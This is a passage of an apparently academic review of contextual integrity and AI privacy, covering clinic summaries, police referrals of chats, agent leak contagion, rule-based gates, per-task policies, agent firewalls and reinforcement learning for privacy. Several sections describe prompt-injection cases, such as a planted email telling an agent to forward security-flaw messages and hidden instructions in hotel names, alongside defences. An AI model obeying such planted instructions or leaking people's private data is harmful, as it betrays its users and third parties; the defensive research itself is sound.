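| The patient edits the summary and sends it herself, and only the doctor sees it | Legitimate | It works like a form filled in before a visit |
| The assistant sends it under a standing permission, and only the doctor sees it | Unsettled | Patients may become less candid with the assistant |
| The same, but an insurer can open the record | Not legitimate | Patients could pay for confiding, and would learn not to |
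| The patient arrives unconscious, and the assistant sends only a list of her medicines | Legitimate | Treatment can't wait, and the list reveals little else |

Diamantis points out that the theory does not specify whether the purposes of a context outweigh general values. But in three of these four versions the levels agree, so no ranking is needed. The second version is hard, but the test at least identifies a fact that a clinic could check by offering summaries to some patients and not to others, and seeing whether the first group became more guarded.

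### When companies report chats to the police

AI companies already pass some chats to outside recipients without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "proactive referral" and adapts the legitimacy test to it. The paper describes two cases. In September 2026, Florida police arrested a woman who had written to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

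People have not yet settled on norms for conversations with AI, so Cheon and colleagues start from a protective default, under which a company may use a chat only to produce answers and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this default is a moral choice rather than a norm they observed among users.

They then divide the flow into five stages (conversation, automatic detection, review by staff, referral and later use) and identify what changes at each. This prevents a justification for one stage from covering them all. A company may be right to warn the police about an attack, but prosecutors who later use the same chat to punish the user need a separate justification.

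To decide when a referral is justified, Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: HIPAA, the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm, so a referral without it can't be justified. Only California's rules require an identifiable target, so a company may make narrow exceptions to that condition if it discloses them in advance. Three evaluators then read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed the specific facts that lead to a referral, or whether it tells users afterwards, so users can't know whether the companies have careful internal rules.

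The result here depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Cheon and colleagues compare chats with counselling, private messages and online posts, and rely mainly on the first two because users don't write chats for others to read. Starting from online posts, which companies monitor under their own rules, would have given a more lenient result. Prégent calls this the problem of invalid comparison. Nissenbaum compared web searches with library records, which librarians keep strictly confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. If she had compared the web with magazines or television, which also provide the public with information, the norm would have been openness.

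Prégent would apply the theory to severely disruptive technology only in retrospect, which seems too strict. Cheon and colleagues give a reason for their comparison that others can check and dispute, and a company deciding how to respond to an alarming chat can't wait twenty years for a norm to develop.

### What tests of models lose without T4

According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, all nine audited studies omit the legitimacy test, and four of them treat laws, policies or people's ratings as settling whether a norm is legitimate. Ganesh and colleagues find that attempts to put the theory into practice tend to fix the norms in advance.

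If a fixed answer key lists the permitted flows, any flow that nobody thought of counts as a violation. The summary that the patient edited and sent herself would count as a leak because no patient did this when the researchers wrote the key. If the key copies entrenched norms, every familiar flow counts as acceptable, including the unjust ones. A benchmark from 1955 would have rewarded a model for telling the husband and penalised it for telling the wife. Training a model on such a key also teaches it these mistakes.

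*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) does use the legitimacy test, along with the five parameters, to analyse whether an agent should take an action.

Benchmark builders could similarly give each flow two labels, one for whether it breaches a norm and one for whether the breach is justified. They could also vary the facts, as in the four versions of the clinic summary. Those would make good test cases, because if a model gives all four the same verdict, its verdict doesn't depend on who can open the record or whether the patient chose to send it.

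An agent should not overrule a norm just because it can make a case for doing so, since a capable model could probably defend almost any disclosure by appealing to somebody's interests. It is safer for developers to apply the test before they release a system, and for the agent to ask its user when a flow has no precedent.

### How models and norms drift apart

The simplest cause of drift is that a model's training text and a benchmark's labels both go out of date. Suppose norms have changed for 10 of a benchmark's 100 flows since researchers labelled them. A model that follows today's norms perfectly will score 90%, while one that follows the old norms can score 100%. The benchmark can therefore rank the outdated model higher, and readers can't tell from the results that this has happened.

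Labels will go out of date fastest where norms are still forming. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe a vignette survey by Smirity Kaushik and colleagues, who asked 600 people when workers should disclose that they used AI. The survey's motivating example is a new software engineer whose employer gives no guidance on disclosure. Workers who admit to using AI may seem less competent, which discourages openness even where employers want it. People may answer differently than they did in 2026 once nearly everyone uses AI at work. Researchers could give the same vignettes to comparable groups every year or two and retire the labels that no longer fit. Some systems can accept new norms while running, or learn them from people's disapproval, but someone still has to notice that a norm has changed.

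People may also stop objecting to a practice because they think objecting is useless. *Group discussion improves discrimination between privacy contexts* describes digital resignation, in which people approve of data sharing more or less regardless of the data, the recipient or the purpose. If resignation spreads, average approval ratings rise even though nobody thinks better of the practice.

The effect sometimes runs the other way. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about flows of inferences and predictions that AI had made about them. To their surprise, as Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report, the more resigned people rated these flows as *less* appropriate. So researchers can't correct for resignation by taking a few points off every rating. They would have to measure it separately, and use the legitimacy test to judge practices that people merely put up with.

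### Agents that copy one another

AI systems may also alter the norms by which people judge them. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) studied a related effect among agents in a simulated social network modelled on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents post. Each of the 2,533 agents had an invented human owner and a private profile of roughly 97 facts about that person's health, money, work and other matters. The agents ran on GPT-5 and two smaller versions. Over 25 simulated days, they wrote about 111,000 posts and replies in 124 communities. GPT-5-nano then judged whether each post or reply revealed private facts about the agent's owner.

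When a reply leaked something, the next reply in the thread also leaked in 12.8% of cases. After a clean reply the figure was 1.6%, and the overall rate was 1.8%. Priyanshu and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase and as social contagion. (Their introduction gives 5.1 times, which doesn't match these figures.)

Contagion is one possible explanation, but the topic of a thread is another. Leak rates ran from under 2% in communities about memory and agents' tools to over 16% in the one for introductions. Two leaks in a row may therefore mean only that both agents were introducing themselves. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 5% of replies are in communities with a leak rate of 16%, that the rest are in communities with a rate of 1%, and that no agent influences any other. The overall rate is then

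*0.05 × 16% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 1.8%*

and the chance of a leak straight after another leak is

*(0.05 × 0.16² + 0.95 × 0.01²) ÷ 0.0175 ≈ 7.9%*

After a clean reply, the chance is about 1.6%. The shares in this example are invented, but they show that topic alone could produce a nearly fivefold increase. The remaining gap between 7.9% and 12.8% might come from contagion or from a finer difference between threads.

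A second experiment was more controlled. Priyanshu and colleagues put one agent at a time into a frozen copy of the site. They used five versions of the copy, four of which included planted, highly rated posts in which agents casually shared details about their owners. They ran seven models a total of 7,000 times. Comparing the five versions would be a fairly direct test of whether such posts cause leaks, but the main results combine them. In those results, telling the agent to keep private information to itself helped some models much more than others. The number of leaking posts fell from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,889 to 2,194 for GPT-5-mini.

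Priyanshu and colleagues call their counts an upper bound, partly because the judge may have made mistakes. The judge was also given each post without the surrounding thread, so it lacked the context to assess what the community expected. The models in the study are well behind current ones.

Even if the contagion is real, it is only a change in the agents' conduct. Priyanshu and colleagues write that the community redefines what seems locally appropriate, but the people in the profiles are not members of that community and have not agreed to the change. The agents' habits would become a privacy norm only if people started to expect them. This could happen if people read such posts every day, or if companies trained new models on the posts and those models then wrote people's messages. The experiment did not test either possibility.

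### Who should decide

Companies now make many of these decisions by default. Cheon and colleagues point out that even where the law permits a referral to the police, the company is the first to judge whether a chat meets the legal requirements. Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University, whose talk PrivaCI summarises, argues that users of large platforms find it increasingly hard to take part in setting norms. He adds that contextual integrity has no explicit vocabulary for degrees of vulnerability. In the clinic example, a patient who depends on the only clinic in town can hardly refuse its software.

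The deliberation that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend would cover new flows as well as existing norms. They cite Daniel Susser and Matteo Bonotti, who argued for public deliberation in 2024. Deliberation has an advantage over a survey because someone who rates the clinic summary in ten seconds will not think to ask whether an insurer can open the record, but somebody in a group probably will.

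There is some evidence for this. *Group discussion improves discrimination between privacy contexts* reports two preregistered experiments (their plans were fixed in advance) that brought people together in person and tested ways to make them distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable data practices. As the title indicates, discussion helped. But sharper distinctions aren't always better. For example, a group of doctors in 1955 might have discussed cancer and become surer that wives shouldn't be told.

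It therefore matters who takes part and what power they have. A common proposal is the mini-public, a small group of citizens who study a question together, as in a citizens' jury. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues against letting such groups make binding decisions, because this would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the political system as a whole, but favours other political uses for them. The objection is especially strong for privacy norms, because a norm has to be shared, and twenty people who have spent a weekend studying the evidence may end up with views that the wider public doesn't hold.

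For the clinic summary, a panel that included patients could recommend a default and publish its reasons, including the facts it relied on. Medical bodies or legislators, who answer to more people, could then adopt or reject the default, and individual patients could still decline to send anything. The panel should also set a date to review its recommendation, because the accuracy of the summaries and who can read them could change with the next version of the software.

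## Writing norms down as rules that a system enforces

Suppose a panel recommends that patients approve every summary before an assistant sends it to a clinic. The assistant's developers could put the recommendation in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Or they could write it as an explicit rule and have an ordinary program, outside the model, check each flow and block any that breaks the rule. Such a program can't be persuaded to make an exception, but it can enforce only norms that are stated precisely enough for it to check.

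### Norms as logical formulas

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) divides norms into positive ones, which allow a flow, and negative ones, which disallow it. Simplified, a norm combines three statements: the sender, recipient and subject have certain roles (*R*), the information is of a certain type (*T*), and a certain condition, such as consent, holds (*C*).

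*positive norm: R and T and C*

*negative norm: if R and T, then C*

A positive norm means that information may pass if the condition holds, and a negative norm that it may pass only if the condition holds. A flow is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative one:

*(P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)*

Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, take examples from HIPAA. One positive norm allows a health-care provider to disclose health information for treatment. One negative norm, leaving aside its exceptions, allows the disclosure of psychotherapy notes only if the patient has authorised it. In something close to their notation, the negative norm is

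*if send(a, b, m, t) and tagged(m, q, psychotherapy-notes), then consents(q, send(a, b, m), t′) for some t′ < t*

In words, if *a* sends *b* a message *m* at time *t*, and *m* contains psychotherapy notes about *q*, then *q* must have agreed to the disclosure at an earlier time *t′*.

Suppose a psychiatrist sends psychotherapy notes to the patient's surgeon to help with treatment, without the patient's authorisation. The flow satisfies the positive norm but not the negative one, so it is a violation. Sending the surgeon blood test results is fine, because the negative norm applies only to psychotherapy notes. Sending those results to the patient's employer would also be a violation, because no positive norm allows it.

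Members of the same group formalised the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule and an American law on financial privacy in this way, so the form can cover a great deal. Some logicians had doubted that temporal logic, the kind Barth and colleagues used, could express real-life norms at all. In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina (2016) answered with an example in which collecting personal information without a court's authorisation is forbidden, but destroying the information before anyone looks at it excuses the offence. Temporal logic can state both rules without contradiction.

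Checking the formulas is harder than writing them. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), enforcement in the 2006 work was limited to a simpler version of the logic. Later methods can handle more, but some conditions depend on facts that are not recorded anywhere a program could look them up. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, but the suspicion does not appear in any log. Programs have the same difficulty checking whether information is shared "for treatment", because that depends on somebody's purpose.

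Datta and colleagues therefore let each statement be true, false or unknown. Their program checks a log of disclosures as far as it can and returns the unknown parts as a shorter formula for a human auditor to settle. The check happens after the disclosure, when more facts are available, whereas a program that has to stop an agent's message before it is sent can't wait for an auditor.

### A gate in front of a clinic's records

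*Privacy Conductor* avoids the problem by checking only facts that a clinic already keeps on file. Staff and patients ask an assistant for documents, and a program between the assistant and the document store decides which ones the assistant receives. A "policy authority", which may be a person, a group or a regulation, has labelled each document with a sensitivity level and a list of roles that may receive it. The authority also records which patients each member of staff is responsible for. For every request, the program asks:

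1. Does the requester have an active role, such as doctor?
2. Does that role count in the context where the requester is acting? A doctor doing administrative work does not get a doctor's access.
3. Is the role on the document's list?
4. If the document is sensitive, is the requester assigned to this patient?

A single "no" means refusal. The program never reads the wording of the request, so a clever pretext makes no difference.

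The researchers invented 105 documents and 24 people and tested all 2,520 combinations. The program allowed 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the labels required. This shows that the program works, but not that the labels are good. The researchers then had seven configurations of six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, write the labels instead.

The models matched the original sensitivity level on 78–86% of documents, but matched the list of roles on only 23–80%. With their labels, the program wrongly released documents in 9 to 64 cases and wrongly refused in 26 to 100. GPT-5.4's labels caused the fewest wrong releases but blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate requests (39%). When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed. Taking a majority vote of the five runs did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrong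 releases, more than any single run.

The researchers' explanation is convincing. The text of a lab report shows that it is a lab report, but not which staff the clinic has decided to trust with it. One person wrote the original labels, so another person might have disagreed with them about as often as some of the models did, but that can't explain why individual models gave inconsistent answers.

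Two features of the design limit what it protects. It represents the transmission principle only through roles and assignments, so a doctor gets an assigned patient's file whether the reason is treatment or curiosity. It also controls what the assistant receives but not what the assistant writes. In the sick-day example, the program would give the assistant the clinic's letter because the employee is entitled to read it, and the assistant could still tell the manager about the Crohn's disease.

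### A policy for each task

To catch that message, a program has to check what the agent does. But nobody could write rules in advance for everything a personal assistant might be asked to do. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write a new policy for each task and an ordinary program enforce it.

The model that writes the policy sees the user's request, descriptions of the agent's tools, some example policies and any information the developer has marked as trusted, such as folder names and email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails, because an attacker could hide instructions there. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, with what limits, and why. The user can approve the policy before the agent starts, but doesn't have to.

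In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. If the agent tries to delete something, the program blocks the action and returns the reason, and the agent can then try a different action.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this on 20 tasks with files and email, running each task five times. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. Forwarding them would be proper only if the user had asked the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails.

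| Policy | Average tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked improper forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The policies written for each task blocked the forwarding and performed almost as well as the permissive policy. The test was small, though, and included only this one planted email. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is long obsolete, so a current one would probably write better policies.

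A better model would still lack information. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that if a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the policy writer can't foresee which actions to allow, because it can't read the email. The same restriction affects privacy. For the sick-day message, the policy writer could limit the recipient to the manager, but without seeing the clinic's letter, it would have no particular reason to exclude a diagnosis from the text unless it already knew the norm about sick leave.

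### Filters between two agents

An assistant that books a trip may exchange many messages with a travel company's agent. Each question may seem reasonable, but the answers together can reveal far more than the booking needs. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) puts one filter on what the assistant receives and another on what it sends.

The incoming filter turns the other agent's message into a form with fixed fields. A language model fills in entries such as the price per night and the room type, and then a program deletes any field or value that the form does not permit. Hotel names could carry hidden instructions, so the program replaces them with labels such as "hotel_1". The form has no field for a warning that only one room is left and the user must book now, so the warning is removed. The program checks that the price is a number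 but not that it is true, so a false price would still get through.

The outgoing filter can allow an item of the user's data, block it or make it less precise before the assistant sees it. For example, a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". This improves on AirGapAgent, which either passes an item on or withholds it. In the theory's terms, the filter changes the information type, which is often the best solution. In the sick-day example, the manager should receive "ill", rather than "Crohn's disease" or nothing.

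Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters against 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for attacks on privacy and from 60% to 3% for attacks meant to manipulate the assistant's behaviour. The quality of the completed tasks stayed the same or improved.

A language model derives the outgoing filter's rules from example conversations, some ordinary and some with an attacker. The ordinary ones are a questionable source of norms because, as Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge, assistants tend to overshare even when nobody is attacking them. If an assistant gave its user's full address to every hotel in the examples, the model might derive a rule that allows this. But the rules are written down, so a person could find that one and change it.

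### Deriving new decisions from old ones

None of these designs adapts to the individual user, though people differ on matters such as whether to give a restaurant their phone number. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ARIEL, which infers new decisions from those a user has already made.

Suppose a user has let a bank have their full social security number to open an account. If the bank now asks for only part of the number, for the same purpose, the earlier approval should cover it. The reverse does not hold, since someone who gave part of the number may not want to give all of it. ARIEL applies this reasoning as follows:

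1. A language model ranks the possible values of each parameter except the subject, using the user's past decisions and, where these give no guidance, its own sense of what people usually accept. It ranks types of information by sensitivity, for instance, and recipients by trust.
2. When a request arrives, a program finds past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. The model places the two differing values in the ranking.
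4. If the user approved a past request that was at least as risky, that counts as a vote to share. If the user refused one that was no riskier, that counts as a vote to refuse.
5. The majority decides. If there are no votes, or equal numbers on each side, ARIEL asks the user.

Flemings and colleagues tested this on answers from two earlier surveys, one about voice assistants and one about students' data. They gave the system 60 of each person's answers and had it predict ten more. The table gives the results for GPT-5 on the survey about students' data. The F1 score is high only if the system finds most of the flows a person approved of and rarely approves other flows.

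| Method | Requests decided, of 3,020 | F1 for approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own sense of general norms | 3,020 | 62.9% |
| The person's past decisions in the prompt | 3,020 | 74.0% |
| The same, with the option to abstain | 2,961 | 74.4% |
| ARIEL | 1,603 | 84.8% |
| Past decisions in the prompt, on ARIEL's 1,603 requests | 1,603 | 82.0% |

Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL cut the error by 40.6%, from 25.6 points (third row) to 15.2 (fourth row). But ARIEL decided only about half of the requests, and these were easier. On those requests, it beat putting past decisions in the prompt by only 0.1 to 5.4 points across the three large models and both surveys. Flemings and colleagues accept that most of the gain comes from recognising which requests to leave to the user. That is valuable, but a user who had to decide 47% of requests might soon stop reading them.

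The researchers also examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes. Ten came from poor rankings, often because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the person's past decisions. Five came from placing a value wrongly, and five from people who contradicted themselves. For example, one person refused to share bank details for making transactions but agreed to share them when no purpose was stated.

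A single ranking may also be wrong in principle, since someone may guard their income more closely than their social security number with a parent, but guard the number more closely with a friend. ARIEL also doesn't detect when a user's views change. Flemings and colleagues suggest periodically checking some decisions with the user.

### Teaching an agent in conversation

Users could also tell the agent when they change their minds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, an agent that turns such statements into rules and works out which one applies when they conflict. Each rule has a context, a behaviour and a verdict of obligatory, optional or impermissible. SocialBot treats sharing as forbidden unless a rule permits it.

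A permission can lose its force in two ways. A later prohibition that is at least as broad cancels it entirely. A prohibition that covers only part of it makes an exception, whichever came first. The first three statements below are the ones Olson and colleagues use to introduce the problem:

| Karli says, in this order | What the agent may then share |
|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records." | Nothing medical |
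| "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." | Her prescriptions, with her husband |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children." | The same, and her health conditions with her children |
| "Do not share my medical records." | Nothing medical |

In the last line, Karli may have meant only to repeat her general rule, but she has also cancelled what she said about her husband and children. The agent could ask her whether she meant to do that.

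Applying the rules also depends on what the agent knows. In another example, Karli allows the agent to share her medical records but tells it not to upset her husband. It follows logically that the agent must withhold anything that would upset him, but the agent still has to work out what that includes.

SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test conversations. In one, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his taste in drinks with Socrates, and then allows sharing his taste in juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer, because the permission doesn't mention Socrates and so doesn't lift the ban on telling him.

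Olson and colleagues wrote the conversations and the correct answers themselves, and covered only simple preferences and two users. The result, like the perfect score in *Privacy Conductor*, shows that the program follows its rules. It gives little evidence of how well SocialBot would handle the vague and incomplete instructions people normally give.

### Flows that no rule covers

The people who write the rules will not think of everything, so it matters what each system does with a flow they missed.

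| System | Who supplies the rules | A flow that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Privacy Conductor* | The policy authority | Refused |
| Tsai and Bagdasarian | A model, for each task | Blocked, with a reason the agent can act on |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | A model, from example conversations | Incoming content without a field disappears |
| Flemings and colleagues | The user's past decisions, ranked by a model | The user decides |
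| Olson and colleagues | The user, in conversation | Refused |

Developers can find some of the gaps before release. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes a rule-based system for preventing data leaks. In addition to the rules it enforces, the system has a second set describing flows it should certainly allow or block. Some of these are so obvious that the source documents omit them. For example, the documents on student records don't say that a student may send her own data to herself. If the enforced rules block that message, they are incomplete.

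A gap in the rules is easier to fix than a fault in a model. When *Privacy Conductor* releases the wrong document, the clinic can trace the mistake to one entry in one label and correct it. Written rules also let outsiders judge the norm. Anyone who read a 1955 rule that sent women's cancer diagnoses to their husbands could have objected to it. Objecting is much harder when the norm exists only in a model's weights.

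People still have to object when a rule stops serving the purpose of its context. In the 2006 model, as Kafura (2009) lists its parts for a university course in *Contextual Integrity*, a context is just a group of roles. It has no purposes, so a program using the model can't detect that a rule has stopped serving health care. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* describes a project to model how norms drift over time, with a classroom discussion board as an example. Even with a good model of drift, people would have to decide whether the new norm was better than the old one.

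Rules that come from the user have a different weakness. They record the user's preference, which is not enough when the information is about someone else. ARIEL assumes that the information is always about the user, so an approval to share the calendar would also cover Dana's operation. SocialBot follows one person's rules at a time and could not weigh the mother's wishes against the aunt's expectations.

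SocialBot also represents every obligation as a permission. Karli's instruction about her children allows the agent to tell them but never causes it to do so. If a hospital cook taught the agent not to mention illness at work, the agent would not mention salmonella either, because it has no way to represent the duty to report it.

Refusing whatever the rules don't cover isn't always safe. If a patient arrives unconscious and the only free doctor is not assigned to them, *Privacy Conductor* withholds the record of their penicillin allergy. The clinic could add a rule for emergencies, but the program would have to check whether there was an emergency, and a dishonest doctor could claim one at any time. It would be better to release the record at once, log the reason the doctor gave, and have a person check it the next day, much as Datta and colleagues propose for conditions that a program can't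 evaluate.

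## Prompting and training models to judge flows themselves

A rule may withhold an unconscious patient's allergy record because nobody foresaw the emergency. A language model can infer from the situation that the doctor needs the record now. Some developers therefore leave the judgement to the model, prompting it to reason about each flow before it acts or training it until it shares the right things. The model can then judge even a flow nobody anticipated, but it is often hard to tell which norm it applies and where that norm came from.

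### Information flow cards

In an early attempt, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues built an assistant that fills in web forms (*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, 2024). In most versions, a supervisor model approves or rejects each field, and a second model fills in only the approved ones. In the version based on contextual integrity, the supervisor first writes an information flow card, which lists the five parameters, the wider context and the purpose of the form. The supervisor then judges whether the flow is appropriate.

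The researchers tested the designs on 14 kinds of form, such as those for opening a bank account or subscribing to a clothes shop's newsletter. In the table, leakage is the share of fields the assistant filled in when it should have left them blank. Utility is the share of fields it should have filled in and did fill in correctly.

| Design | Gemini Ultra: leakage | Gemini Ultra: utility | Mistral Small: leakage | Mistral Small: utility |
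|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, told to withhold what is inappropriate | 21% | 79% | 77% | 72% |
| Supervisor answers yes or no | 3% | 82% | 38% | 84% |
| Supervisor gives reasons | 2% | 79% | 27% | 79% |
| Supervisor writes a flow card | 1% | 86% | 6% | 81% |

With Gemini Ultra, nearly all of the drop in leakage came from having a separate supervisor. The card added little, though it made a large difference with the weaker Mistral Small. Both models are obsolete, and a current model may need the card even less than Gemini Ultra did. The card also made verdicts more consistent when the researchers reworded a form.

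To create the answer key, eight raters judged whether a form could serve its purpose without a given item, which is a question about data minimisation. An item counted as necessary only if no rater disagreed. Where an American statute applied, it replaced the raters' answer, and at least 37 of the 87 "necessary" labels came from statutes. About a quarter of the labels were "unsure", and for those the correct response was to ask the user. The supervisor was not given these labels as rules, so its verdicts came from its training and its prompt.

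### Reasoning about each flow before acting

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which applies a similar idea to agents that send messages. Following a single prompt, the model lists the flows a message would involve, with all five parameters, marks each "allow" or "withhold" with a reason, and then writes the message. A developer can add guidelines, such as keeping phone numbers private. Without them, the model uses only the norms it learned in training.

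On PrivacyLens, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. The researchers also built a live version of the test, in which agents used tools such as Gmail and Notion, and tested OpenAI's o3 on it. In tasks with two tools, o3 leaked in 24.3% of cases when it had only a general instruction to be discreet, and in 6.7% with PrivacyChecker. PrivacyChecker helped less in tasks with three tools, where it lowered the rate from 28.6% to 16.7%.

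*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to go through every personal detail it has and say whether sharing it is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and why. According to Lan's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, this prompt reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's PrivacyLens leak rate from 30.4% to 23.1%. The reduction looks much smaller than PrivacyChecker's, but the two studies have no model in common, so the figures can't show which prompt is better.

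It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the theory. In Goel and Gurevych's experiment, telling agents to think about the recipient's norms worked only slightly better than telling them to read no more than the task required. Any instruction that makes a model stop and sort its data may produce much of the gain.

Prompting worked less well on the CIMemories benchmark, whose abstract Schneier quotes. Prompts that urged models to protect privacy made them share everything or nothing, when they should have decided case by case. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. The results may differ from those on PrivacyLens because PrivacyLens is built around improper flows, so general caution helps there but not on CIMemories.

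Some mistakes happen because the situation is ambiguous. An agent asked about a colleague's absence may not have been told whether the manager already knows about the illness. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, 2025) uses the model's explanations to find such gaps and then fills them in. This raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%, and made verdicts depend less on the wording of the prompt. The method supplies missing facts, but the norm still comes from the model.

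A model's reasoning can itself leak private information. If it writes "the user has Crohn's disease, which I should not mention" in its reasoning, someone else may be able to read the diagnosis there. *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their answers.

### Rewarding a model for what it shares

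Prompting relies on the judgement a model already has. Lan and colleagues also tried to improve that judgement with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

They needed scenarios with known answers, and GPT-4 wrote them in three steps:

1. The researchers combined a setting, such as email or chat, with one of ten domains, such as health care or family, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
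2. GPT-4 turned each combination into several vignettes. Each had a task, a sender, a recipient, a subject, a list of information the task requires and a list of information the agent must not share.
3. GPT-4 filled in names and details, mixed the two kinds of information together and picked out keywords for each item.

The model being trained sees the mixture without the labels. It writes its reasoning and then its answer, and a program looks for the keywords in the answer:

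*reward = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)*

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. For each request the model writes a group of answers, and training favours those that beat the group's average:

*advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation*

Suppose the sick-day message had the required keywords "ill" and "Thursday" and the restricted keywords "Crohn's" and "gastroenterology". The formula would then give these rewards:

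| Agent's answer | Required | Restricted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, back on Thursday | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Ill with Crohn's disease, back on Thursday | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Ill with a chronic bowel condition, back on Thursday | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Asks the employee what to tell the manager | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The third answer breaches the norm but gets full marks, because the program only matches words. The thesis concedes that the keyword reward is coarse. The last row is more worrying, because the reward teaches the model not to ask first, which is often the right thing to do when a norm is unsettled.

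Lan and colleagues trained on 590 examples and kept 73 for testing. On their own test, an answer is "complete" if it contains everything required and nothing restricted. These are the results for four of the six models in the main experiment, with the PrivacyLens figures as Microsoft reports them:

| Model | Complete, before → after training | PrivacyLens leak rate: original | With reasoning prompt | After training |
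|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% → 48.4% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.5% → 50.0% | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% → 73.4% | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 62.5% | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% |

Training improved every model on the researchers' own test, and the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen outscored the untrained Qwen twice its size. Mistral's huge gain calls for some caution because the scores before and after training may not cover the same examples. The earlier scores all match fractions with a denominator of 49, and the later ones match fractions with a denominator of 64. Versions of Llama and Qwen that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did worse after training than the ordinary versions. The researchers suspect this is because those models had specialised in science and code.

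PrivacyLens is the better test because Lan and colleagues did not write it. On that benchmark, training clearly beat the reasoning prompt for both Qwen models. Mistral leaked slightly less with the prompt than with training, but the prompt lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3, while the trained model scored 1.84. Llama did not improve, but it leaked little to begin with, and its helpfulness score of 1.05 suggests that it was also doing little of what it was asked to do.

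GPT-4 determined the norms in this work, both what a task needs and what each of the three principles forbids. No human checked these norms against a community's expectations, and the thesis lists human-labelled data as future work. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning but treats privacy and safety as questions of legal compliance, so its model learns from statutes, as GoldCoin's did.

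### A second model that gives advice

Lan and colleagues change the agent model itself, whereas Wen and colleagues leave the agent as it is and add a small second model, the instructor, to advise it. Whenever the agent reads something new, such as an incoming email, the instructor reads it too and writes short guidance: "Decline the request for the credit score. Only confirm the session times." The agent then decides what to do.

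The timing distinguishes this from two common defences. A privacy prompt is given at the start, before anyone knows what the other party will ask, and a guard model acts at the end, when it can only allow or block a finished message. Wen and colleagues found that guards often let leaks through because the sensitive data had reached the agent in an earlier message that nobody blocked. The guard treated this as evidence that passing the data on was acceptable, an inference that contextual integrity warns against.

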